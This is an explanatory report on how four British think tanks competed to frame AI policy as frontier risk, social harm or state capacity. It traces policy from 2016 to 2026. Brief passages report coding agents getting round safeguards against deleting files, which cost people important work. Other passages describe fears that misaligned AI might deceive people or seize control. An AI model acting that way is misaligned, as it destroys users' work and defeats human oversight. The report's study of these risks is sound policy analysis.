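# How British think tanks competed to define AI as frontier risk or social harm

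## The four organisations and British AI policy before the summer of 2023

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a subject of British government policy since about 2016. For most of that time ministers saw it as a source of economic growth that brought some familiar problems, such as biased decisions and the misuse of personal data. In 2023 they turned their attention to the risk that the most capable AI models might help someone cause a catastrophe, or might escape human control. Research organisations in London had been pressing both views on government, as well as a third. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute represent the main positions. These four organisations disagreed partly about facts, but mostly about what AI policy was for.

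### Three descriptions of one chatbot

A frame is an account of what the problem is, who is responsible for it and what should be done. People who agree on every fact can still hold different frames.

Suppose a benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to answer claimants' questions. A contractor built it on an American company's large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from a very large amount of text to produce human-like answers. The chatbot tells a disabled man that he cannot claim a payment he is entitled to, and he gives up.

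In the social-harm frame, AI policy should first address harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, wrongful decisions and lack of redress. Someone who takes this view will ask whether the chatbot fails disabled people more often than it fails other people, whether the man can find out that it misled him, and who he can complain to. On this view, the office and its contractor are responsible. The remedy is mostly legal: duties to test a system before using it on the public, and regulators with the power to enforce them. On its *About* page, the Ada Lovelace Institute states the general principle that the benefits of data and AI “must be justly and equitably distributed”.

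The frontier-risk frame focuses on the underlying model. It holds that AI policy should first prevent catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control, from the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which the British government has called “frontier AI” since 2023. The same model that answers questions about benefits, or its successor a year later, might give a terrorist useful help with a pathogen. On this view, responsibility lies with the few companies that can afford to train such models, and the state should test them for dangerous abilities and, if necessary, stop their release. The use of AI in a benefits office is a minor concern, though it could matter more in the long run, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page lists the gradual handover of important decisions to AI as an example of extreme risk.

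In the state-capacity frame, the main danger is that the state lacks the skills, computing power and institutions to use or govern AI. The chatbot illustrates this because nobody in the office could have built it, tested it or judged whether its price was fair. The man's lost claim matters, but so do the weeks that other claimants wait for a letter because the office uses too little technology. On this view, government is responsible and should hire engineers, buy computing power and rebuild its institutions. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025), the institute's leaders argue that “the 20th-century model of government is no longer fit for purpose”.

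A minister could agree that the chatbot wronged the man, that the model might be dangerous, and that the office did not know what it was buying. But each description implies a different first task for the same small group of officials, and different legislation for Parliament.

Political scientists call a person or body that carries a frame into government a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs invest time, money and reputation in pushing a problem and a ready solution onto the agenda, and in return they may gain a law, a new institution or simply influence.

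A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and a willing politician coincide. Officials may then take up within weeks a proposal they had ignored for years, but one that is not ready usually has to wait for the next window.

### Who the four are

| | Founded | Legal status | Kind of funder | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Around 2020, as Alpenglow | Non-profit company | Philanthropic funds, several of them concerned with catastrophic risk | British ministers and officials |
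| Tony Blair Institute | December 2016 | Not-for-profit company limited by guarantee; Tony Blair is the sole member | Private donors, notably the Larry Ellison Foundation | Political leaders in more than 40 countries |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Early 2018 | Research institute that a charitable trust set up | The Nuffield Foundation, with smaller grants from others | Policymakers, regulators and the public |
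| Alan Turing Institute | 2015 | Registered charity and company limited by guarantee | The state, through its research councils | Researchers, government and industry |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks, which are unlikely events that would do very great damage to a country or the world, such as a severe pandemic. The most extreme are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent collapse. The organisation has its office in Whitehall, among the ministries, and offers government "extra hands". Its co-founder Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, according to *Sophie Dannreuther*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The organisation names some of the ideas of effective altruism among its sources of inspiration. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most good per unit of money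 or effort, and part of it gives priority to existential risk. The organisation's donors overlap with that movement. By June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry. It received a further $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in March 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, according to the institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* page.

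These sums are small compared with the Tony Blair Institute's. Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, merged his earlier organisations into it and gave it $8.8 million, and its *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2017* (2018) put first-year turnover at $34.8 million. By 2024 turnover had reached $161.3 million and the institute employed an average of 786 people. In most of its projects it advises governments directly, so it is part think tank and part consultancy. Much of the growth followed gifts from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Democracy for Sale's *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, an article in an investigative newsletter, puts his foundation's gifts and pledges since 2021 at £257 million or more.

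The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, committed £5 million over five years to establish the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute claims independence from government, universities and the private sector. Its *Our funders* page slightly qualifies that claim, listing a grant from a public research council among its additional funding, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, and the Alan Turing Institute among its founding partners.

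The Turing is a publicly funded national institute rather than a think tank in the usual sense. Most of its work is scientific research, and policy advice is one of several tasks. Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a state body that funds science, created it in 2015, according to MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*, which reproduces the institute's own description. At first it dealt only with data science. It added AI in 2017, according to the Alan Turing Institute (2024).

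Public funding gives the state a say over the Alan Turing Institute that it lacks over the other three organisations. In 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of the research councils, judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money “not yet satisfactory”. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers saw “positive progress” on value for money by the end of November. Turing researchers who criticise government policy are therefore criticising their main funder, as some did in 2022 and 2023.

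### Bias, privacy and growth, 2016 to 2022

In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on robotics and AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the committee's members worried about biased systems and thought that further study should come before regulation. Britain had voted that summer to leave the European Union, and the government was looking for industries in which the country might lead. In 2017 it made AI and data one of four “Grand Challenges” in its industrial strategy and put nearly £1 billion towards research and adoption.

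A House of Lords committee gave the fullest statement of the early view in April 2018. Its members had discussed machines that far surpass human intelligence, but set the subject aside. They wrote that the real opportunities and risks were “of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature”: biased algorithms, loss of privacy and the dominance of a few large technology companies. They also proposed that Britain host a global summit on AI ethics by the end of 2019, but nothing came of the proposal at the time.

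The government agreed with the committee that “blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate” and left each regulator to deal with AI in its own sector. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) found that the results were uneven. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was among the most active regulators and produced a guide to auditing AI systems. The equality regulator published no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021, although discrimination was one of the harms politicians mentioned most. In 2020 three regulators set up a forum to coordinate their digital work, and a fourth joined the following year.

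Talk of catastrophe surfaced occasionally. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring “pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race”. No policy followed directly from the speech. His government's National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan to keep Britain a “global AI superpower”, dealt mainly with growth, with a short passage near the end on the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2022 ministers published a policy paper that asked regulators to concentrate on “high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks”. Regulators who took that literally would have had little reason to spend time on catastrophes that had never happened. In the same year, researchers at the Turing doubted that regulators had the expertise, money and coordination to manage even the ordinary risks.

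This outline comes from Ritchie and his co-authors, who wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI and want a regulator for the most advanced models. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had also written a report with Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Ritchie's group therefore had some reason to find early policy narrow. But the outline is fairly reliable, because Roberts and colleagues describe early policy in much the same way. Two of them worked at the Turing, and their complaint was that ministers were weakening checks on AI for the sake of innovation.

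Johnson resigned in the summer of 2022, and his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days. Rishi Sunak had been prime minister for a few weeks when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, most of whom had never knowingly talked to an advanced AI system.

### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 the UK's new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper (a statement of government policy, often a step towards legislation) titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles to guide the use of AI in every sector. Systems should be safe and secure. People should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its decisions. Systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.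 Someone should be clearly answerable for a system at every stage, from design to use. People harmed by a system should be able to challenge the outcome, which the government called "contestability and redress".

Existing regulators were to apply these principles within their own fields. Ministers declined to create an AI regulator because they thought one would “introduce complexity and confusion”. They also kept the principles out of law for the time being. They expected to require regulators to have “due regard” to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but would drop this plan if the voluntary arrangement worked.

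The government reasoned that risk depends on how AI is used. It said, for example, that a chatbot that sorts customers' queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Roberts and colleagues credited the sector-by-sector approach for recognising this. The benefits office would still have had to follow data protection and equality law. But the white paper changed very little for the man who lost his payment. Under the principle of contestability and redress, the government stated that its approach “will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage”.

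Regulating by use is harder when one model has thousands of uses. The government defined foundation models as models that developers train on a vast quantity of data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks; large language models are one type. It conceded that no single regulator was likely to “catch” them, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. It still decided that “at this point it would be premature to take specific regulatory action”, because ministers feared that rules would stifle innovation and slow adoption. They did ask for views on monitoring the computing power used to train models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. The paper also mentions a Foundation Model Taskforce, which at that point was meant to build British capability.

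The paper mentions catastrophic risk in a box about risk assessment. The government planned a central team to keep a register of AI risks across the economy, and the team's work would include “high impact but low probability” risks such as “existential risks posed by artificial ...” and AI biosecurity risks. (That summer, the House of Lords Library (2023) defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can undertake any intellectual task a human can.) In the next paragraph, ministers added that a pro-innovation approach “involves tolerating a certain degree of risk”.

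So existential risk had entered official policy before the summer of 2023, only eight months after the department's predecessors had steered regulators away from hypothetical risks, but it was a low priority. Elsewhere in the paper, the government illustrated the dangers of AI with six invented cases, including deepfake pornography, a biased credit score and a home full of listening devices. The closest to a catastrophe was a more effective cyber attack. Most of the examples, and four of the five principles, would have suited the social-harm frame, but the paper did not include the powers that advocates of that frame usually ask for.

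Critics focused on this. Ritchie and colleagues report that Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, predicted "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and a complete failure to regulate where no regulator existed. Roberts and colleagues, writing in May, thought the planned central functions were promising on paper but noted that the government had given little detail about their resources or structure. They thought the risk of failure was particularly high for general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors at once.

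## How the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented AI as an extreme risk

In the white paper, ministers promised to track "high impact but low probability" risks, a category that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been pressing on officials since 2021. The centre wanted government to treat AI much as it treats pandemics, as a possible source of rare disasters that the country should prepare for. It used philanthropic money to turn research on catastrophic risk from Oxford and Cambridge into policy proposals. Many included a price and a responsible department, and officials received them in time for decisions they already had to make.

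The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says on its website that immediate political problems draw policymakers' attention away from long-term ones, and calls this "a permanent feature of modern government". If that is right, an official is more likely to act on a proposal that someone else has already costed.

### People and money

*Future Proof*, a report of about fifty pages from June 2021, shows the method most clearly. It had eleven authors, led by Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021). Toby Ord was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-run prospects, and had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Angus Mercer, the centre's chief executive, had been a policy adviser in the office of the international development secretary. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in the Cabinet Office as a strategy consultant.

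Five of the eleven had posts at the Oxford institute, and another five had posts or affiliations at CSER in Cambridge. The eleventh, Jade Leung, was a governance and policy adviser at OpenAI and sat on the centre's board. The centre was therefore publishing the views of its own circle more than surveying expert opinion. It sought political endorsements from a wider range of people. The former Conservative minister Oliver Letwin, the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse praised the report in its opening pages.

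Some of the centre's early money came from donors who were not focused on catastrophe. The EA Forum entry also lists more than £1 million from a private foundation that mainly funds impact investing, social responsibility and work in poorer countries. *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, published by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a much larger commitment. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors. Without the matching money, that is about £1.3 million a year, or roughly 1% of the Tony Blair Institute's turnover. The grant came too late to have influenced what ministers did in 2023.

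Besides publishing reports, the centre places experts in government, according to the EA Forum entry, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes it giving "direct policy advice to senior officials". This advice may matter more than anything the centre publishes, but it rarely leaves a public record, so the centre's influence is hard to measure.

### "Future Proof"

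To give a rough sense of scale, Ord and colleagues noted that many researchers define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their detailed recommendations on particular threats covered only two sources of such disasters, biology and AI. They wrote that climate change and nuclear weapons were better known, while the extreme risks from biology and AI "currently receive much less attention in policy circles".

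In a companion paper, *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, Ord (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. By these estimates, government was neglecting the two largest dangers.

The pairing also helped make the case for treating AI as an extreme risk, because officials in 2021 had just lived through a pandemic but never an AI disaster. The report used Covid-19 as a recent example of a catastrophe that the state had underestimated, and urged ministers not to prepare only for a repeat of it. It compared the public's new interest in preparedness to an immune response that would fade with time.

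The Centre divided the dangers of AI into three kinds. People could deliberately misuse AI, for example by using fake video for political disruption. AI could also cause accidents, which become more serious as it enters vehicles and energy systems. Lastly, it could change society for the worse by locking in historical discrimination, causing mass unemployment or concentrating power in a few companies and states. The Centre also warned that an AI system with human-level abilities and goals that conflicted with ours would be an extreme risk in itself. It cited a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median forecast for general human-level AI was 2040.

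*Future Proof* mentions discrimination, the main concern of the social-harm frame. But it says that policymakers already talked often about bias, transparency and accountability, and neglected the other concerns of AI safety researchers.

Their proposals were modest. A team to measure progress in AI and anticipate its effects would cost £600,000 a year and might be based at the Alan Turing Institute. Placing technical experts in Parliament and the civil service would cost £1.5 million. The government would spend £200,000 a year testing its computer and AI systems for weaknesses throughout their use, partly by having friendly hackers attack them.

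Two proposals for the Ministry of Defence had no price attached. One was a public commitment to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons, and the other was a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry's existing definition covered only machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No system then in development could meet that standard, so Britain was discussing different weapons from other countries.

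The most expensive proposal by far was £35 million a year for a pool of computing power, free to researchers working on AI safety or socially useful applications. The centre argued that recent advances had depended on larger computing budgets than universities could afford. It also asked, without naming a sum, for more research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

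The costed proposals specific to AI total £37.3 million a year, or £2.3 million without the computing pool. None of the AI proposals would have imposed a duty on an AI company. The biology proposals were bolder. Firms that make DNA to order would screen every request for dangerous pathogens, with regulation if they did not all do so voluntarily.

The centre deliberately published its proposals when a spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets, was due and ministers were preparing an AI strategy, a biosecurity review and a national resilience strategy. In March ministers had published the Integrated Review, a plan for security and foreign policy that promised to prepare for unlikely but catastrophic events. The centre welcomed that promise and proposed a way to keep it. It argued that a few tens of millions of pounds would achieve a great deal and barely affect total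 public spending. In the language of policy windows, the centre was trying to attach a ready solution to a problem that ministers already recognised.

### Three lines of defence

Someone in government would have to take responsibility for all this. The companion paper adapted an arrangement that banks and other private firms use to manage risk.

The first line would be the departments, with eight new units of two to six civil servants. One of these, in the business department, would deal with AI. It would follow technical progress, encourage safety research and bring in experts. The second line would be a Chief Risk Officer with their own office, who could assign each risk to a minister and demand a credible plan. The third line would be an independent National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13. It would check the work of the other two and could tell the Chief Risk Officer that the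 business department's plan for AI was inadequate.

Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, split almost equally between running the three lines and a fund for the first improvements.

He and his colleagues based their case on recent failures. The National Risk Register, the government's public list of dangers, had estimated that emerging infectious diseases might cause "up to 100 fatalities". Planners had prepared for influenza but had no plan for a lockdown. They added volcanic ash to the national assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was likely. These examples support the complaint that officials prepare for the last disaster. They are weaker evidence about AI, because officials could have foreseen pandemics and volcanic ash from historical records, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

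### The insurance argument

*Future Proof* described its programme as "an insurance policy for Britain", and the centre still uses the comparison. The comparison rests on a calculation of expected loss, the probability of a disaster in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. The figures below are illustrative and are not the centre's.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost the country £1 trillion, about three times the centre's figure for the cost of Covid-19 in 2020.

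- If the chance each year is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.001 × £1 trillion = £1 billion a year.
- If the chance is 100 times lower, at 0.001%, the expected loss is 0.00001 × £1 trillion = £10 million a year.

A precaution is worth buying if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. At the higher probability, the £37.3 million package of AI proposals would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 4%. At the lower probability, it would cost more than it saved even if it eliminated the risk. The £2.3 million package, which leaves out the computing pool, would have to reduce the risk by 0.23% at the higher probability and 23% at the lower to pay for itself.

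The same number can decide which frame a minister prefers. Imagine that faulty chatbots cause 100,000 people a year to lose £1,000 each in benefits. That is a loss of £100 million a year. It is a tenth of the expected loss from catastrophe on the first assumption and ten times the expected loss on the second. (Money is a crude measure of either harm, and a believer in the social-harm frame would object that wronging people is bad for reasons other than its cost.)

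Nobody can measure the probability. Ord's 1 in 10 chance for AI over a century is about 0.1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, and his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is about 0.001%. Someone who thought AI no more likely than nuclear war to destroy civilisation would therefore use 0.001%. Ord describes all of these figures as rough estimates. They are one scholar's considered judgement, and there is no series of past cases to check them against. They also concern existential catastrophe, which would be far worse than a loss of £1 trillion, so even a low probability might justify a good deal of spending.

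The Treasury also discounts future costs by 3.5% a year, so a £1 trillion loss in 20 years' time counts as about £500 billion today. Part of that rate reflects a pure preference for the present. Ord and colleagues wanted to set this part to zero, and they wanted the Treasury to admit that its formula fails for disasters large enough to shrink the economy.

To deal with unknown odds, the Centre said officials should rate vulnerability, "not just likelihood". They would ask how good the existing defences are, how far the threat comes from outside the government's control, and how fast it would develop. The Centre also wanted civil servants to learn methods for making decisions under great uncertainty, such as robust decision-making, which means choosing a plan that works tolerably well under many assumptions over one that is ideal under a single forecast.

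This is a good answer to an official who leaves a danger off the list because its probability is unknown, since an unknown probability should not be treated as zero. It is less help in deciding how much to spend, which requires some judgement of likelihood. Britain is extremely vulnerable to a large asteroid, but Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at about 1 in 1,000,000 per century, and nobody suggests a large budget for it.

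The argument is therefore most convincing for the cheapest proposals, particularly those that would be useful even without a catastrophe. Technical experts in the civil service could examine both a welfare benefits chatbot and a dangerous model. Justifying a £35 million computing pool requires stronger assumptions or a separate reason, such as its value to science.

### What government took up

Three months after *Future Proof* was published, ministers wrote in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. They promised to work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Several of their other commitments resemble the centre's proposals.

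| Proposal in *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Commitment in the National AI Strategy, September 2021 |
|---|---|
| Measure and forecast progress in AI | A "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress" |
| Place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service | Evaluate technical expertise in government |
| Provide free computing power for safety research | Evaluate "the value of research infrastructure" |
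| Spend more on AI safety research | A national research programme whose emphasis on AI theory "will support safety" |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and redefine autonomous weapons | Neither is among the actions on governing AI, though the Ministry of Defence was to publish its approach to using AI |

The government's commitments closely matched the centre's proposals in subject but were weaker. The centre had asked government to hire experts and buy computing power, and ministers promised only to evaluate both. The passage on long-term risk included no funding. Ten months later, ministers were steering regulators away from hypothetical risks.

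The resemblance does not prove that the centre was responsible. The strategy's closing section says that the AI Council, an independent expert group, "played a key role" in developing the strategy and informing its direction, and does not mention the centre. Concern about unaligned AI was also common among researchers, several of whom advised government by other routes. The texts show only that the centre had written to influence this strategy, that its proposals were available at the right time, and that the strategy covered many of the same topics.

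The work on national resilience offers better evidence that policymakers paid attention to the centre's circle. In a government call for evidence in July 2021, Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, said that government needed to "follow and understand the work of" organisations like Ord's institute, which she named. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee was studying extreme risks at about the same time. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* proposed risk units to the committee, and *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, by Hilton, another *Future Proof* author, discussed flaws in the national risk assessment. The committee later recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer and an independent audit of risk planning, much as Ord had.

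A parliamentary committee received a written proposal and made a similar recommendation. The committee might have recommended a chief risk officer anyway, since the post is familiar in finance and Ord was one of many witnesses. Ministers replied cautiously in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Government, 2022), agreeing "with the spirit" of the committee's report, a phrase that left them free to reject particular recommendations.

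Mercer, Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of the Cambridge centre, made a joint submission in 2022, CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They counted Mordaunt's statement and the passage in the AI strategy as "significant progress". They also reported that officials across Whitehall were exploring the three lines of defence, which would be the clearest sign of influence if an official document confirmed it. But they were still asking for better tracking of AI progress, more technical experts, a chief risk officer and a risk assessment that covered more than the next two years.

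By the end of 2022, the centre had helped to make extreme risk from AI a respectable subject in official documents, but it had much less to show in money, staff or institutions. On its website, the centre now attributes the government's progress partly to Covid-19 and the "extraordinary AI progress" that ChatGPT represents.

### From advice to emergency powers

After the events of 2023, the centre's proposals began to include demands on companies. It had also begun to work with others on AI, and wrote the guide *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023) with CETaS, a security research centre at the Turing. It later proposed a system for reporting AI incidents, according to UKAuthority. The centre warned that DSIT might miss many failures, including cases of bias and failures in public services. Such a system could have alerted the department to the benefits office's chatbot, so on this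 point the frontier-risk and social-harm frames lead to much the same recommendation.

In September 2025 the centre turned to AI emergencies in a report timed for the Labour Party's annual conference. According to TIME, the report contained 34 proposals that the centre hoped to see in the government's delayed AI bill. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, argued that in a crisis ministers would be pulling levers that were "not really attached to anything". They would depend on laws that were 20 or 50 years old and not written with AI in mind.

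Suppose that criminals use an American company's model to attack hospital computer systems. Officials want to know how the attackers are using it, and they want the company to stop them within hours. The centre complains that ministers would depend largely on the company's goodwill. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, Whittaker lists the powers that the centre thinks ministers lack and should have: to demand information from AI companies, direct what the companies do and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

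In this report, the centre again drew on biology, modelling its plan on Britain's approach to biological security. The plan aimed to anticipate, prevent, prepare for and respond to threats. The centre also wanted a published AI security strategy to match the biological one.

Shaffer Shane presented emergency planning as a response to political limits. He told TIME that it meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". Countries that wanted to stay on good terms with Washington were reluctant to regulate the models themselves, but Britain could prepare for the consequences alone. That is realistic, but it gives up part of the original ambition to prevent disasters. The powers would also have gaps, because a company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

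In early 2026 the centre published work on loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, which reproduces the centre's list of publications, dates a paper on how government could manage this risk to 3 February. A day earlier the centre had announced a prototype Loss of Control Observatory, which collects public reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. In some cases, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files and people lost important work. Common Dreams reported that the government's AI institute backed the research.

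The observatory is an attempt to supply some of the evidence that the insurance argument lacked in 2021. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year. The centre thinks the true number is higher, because the count depends on people noticing a problem and posting about it on X, and most of those who do are software developers. A rising count may partly reflect the growing use of AI agents. Nobody knows how often small failures lead to large ones, so a minister cannot yet use the count to judge whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is closer to 0.1% or 0.001%.

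## How the Tony Blair Institute argued for a stronger state in AI

The Tony Blair Institute asked for people, computing power and new institutions that would be useful at almost any level of risk, so its case for action depends much less on how likely a catastrophe is.

Its position therefore doesn't fit fully on either the frontier-risk or the social-harm side. In June 2023, Blair and Hague (2023) warned in *A New National Purpose* that badly aligned AI systems smarter than humans might try to seize "ultimate control". They also listed biased hiring software, threats to privacy and unemployment among the risks. Their answer to nearly all of these was to make the state more capable. Whereas the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had started from a danger and worked out what the state would need to deal with it, Blair and Hague started from the state's weakness and treated the danger as one of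 several reasons to repair it.

Tony Blair and William Hague had made the general argument four months earlier, in the first *New National Purpose* report. According to Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state*, they predicted that Britain would decline unless it became a "strategic state" that made the most of AI, biotechnology and climate technology. In June they applied the same solution to AI.

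### A state that missed the breakthrough

Blair and Hague thought government had failed to see large language models coming. They wrote that its advisers had not noticed the transformer, the design on which these models are built, or the models themselves until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They blamed this partly on where officials looked for advice. Until about 2012 most researchers had a low opinion of neural networks, the approach that later succeeded, and many senior British professors had built their careers on other approaches. The people who understood the newest systems worked for a few companies, mostly American.

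The complaint is a little harsh, since the National AI Strategy included a passage on long-term risk. Blair and Hague still wanted to dissolve the AI Council, which had helped develop the strategy.

The Tony Blair Institute cited figures to show Britain's weakness in AI. Britain had 1.3% of the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. The government seemed to spend £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, just over 1% of its research budget. British industry relied heavily on Google DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory in London.

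Blair and Hague gave three reasons why this mattered for safety. Competition pushes companies to put safety second. A company that controls very advanced AI might become more powerful than the state. And government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict". They concluded that Britain needed its own expertise and machines, under democratic control.

### Ten times the computing power

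Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. A government review had proposed 3,000 of them for researchers across Britain. Blair and Hague wanted 30,000, which by their reckoning was about as many as OpenAI had used to train a single model.

The institute also wanted Britain to have exascale capacity, a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026, renting machines if necessary. Under the existing plan, the British state would have roughly as much computing power in 2026 as OpenAI had needed for GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to spread it across many uses.

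Blair and Hague estimated that the computing power behind leading models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, leading developers would make their own tenfold increase in about 20 months, wiping out the gain, and keeping up would mean buying chips continually. Blair and Hague accepted this, and asked for regular reviews of the total and "multi-decade investment" on the scale of HS2, a high-speed railway that was costing tens of billions of pounds. They did not put a price on the whole programme, but investment on that scale would far exceed the £35 million a year that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had requested for computing in 2021.

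All this computing power is only loosely linked to safety. Testing a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and testers mainly need access to the model and people who know what to look for. Most of the 30,000 accelerators would have served science, start-ups and public services. They could still help with safety, because researchers who work with large models every day are better able to check a company's claims. Blair and Hague also wanted tiered access, so that anyone requesting a lot of public computing power would have to show that they would use it responsibly. They cited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's complaint that the government's review had paid too little attention to such controls.

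### Sentinel

The most ambitious proposal was a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would be good enough to deal with OpenAI and Google DeepMind on equal terms.

Sentinel's first objective was to examine the most capable models for danger. Its staff would invent tests, study how models work internally and find ways to contain them, developing rules as they worked. They would keep some tests secret, because a model trained on the questions could pass without being safe.

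Sentinel was also meant to keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge in understanding AI, and to advise them. For example, it might assess whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years and help coordinate a slowdown. Blair and Hague did not want it to advance capabilities unless safety improved too.

The remaining objective was to look for alternatives to large language models, which companies were concentrating on because they were the easiest to sell. Sentinel would pay for research into algorithms that were easier to interpret and control, in the hope that some would eventually do the same work more safely.

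Combining a laboratory with a regulator is unusual. Blair and Hague defended the idea with the slogan "regulation is research; research is regulation". In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to show that a large model was safe, and developers kept finding unexpected abilities in their models. A regulator with a fixed checklist would soon have been checking the wrong things, whereas one that did its own research could change its tests as it learned.

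Sentinel would have depended on the companies it was meant to watch, which was an obvious weakness. Blair and Hague suggested that the head of a leading commercial laboratory might run it. They also wanted company experts to spend a year at a time in government, and officials to spend time in companies. To guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, they proposed a code of conduct. But they insisted that the code must not be onerous: "Months-long processes and extensive paperwork trails are the enemy."

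Blair and Hague expected Sentinel to fail unless it met several conditions. They said it needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and gave DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide. They thought it better not to fund Sentinel at all than to give it too little to be relevant. They also said it needed tight security, to stop dangerous models from leaking, and the same freedoms as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of ambitious research that can act more quickly than most public bodies.

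Blair and Hague wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute's work on AI and have Sentinel take over its role in the field. In Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, the Turing's director, Adrian Smith, called their comments "ill-informed" and said the two had not consulted widely.

### From a British laboratory to an international regulator

Britain would start Sentinel alone and invite allies to join. It would be modelled partly on CERN, the European physics laboratory shared by many countries, and partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to become the international regulator for AI within five years.

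Companies might begin by voluntarily sharing their models' code and other details. If enough countries joined, this could become a legal duty. Member governments could also refuse to buy any model above a certain level of capability until Sentinel had tested it. This would let governments set conditions on what they buy without regulating the whole market, but it would have little effect on a company that did not need government customers.

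Blair and Hague wanted Britain to seek a framework or treaty at the United Nations on the most urgent dangers. They wanted governments to consider international bans on AI that copies itself autonomously, deceives people strategically or helps to create biological weapons. They thought highly capable AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might also prove too dangerous to develop. They wanted every country, including China, to agree on non-binding founding principles. The declaration that governments signed at the British summit in November 2023 was roughly of this kind.

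For the UK, the Tony Blair Institute recommended lighter rules than the European Union's, close alignment with American standards in the short term, and an AI regulator in the medium term. The government's white paper of March 2023 had rejected such a regulator.

### Reorganising Whitehall

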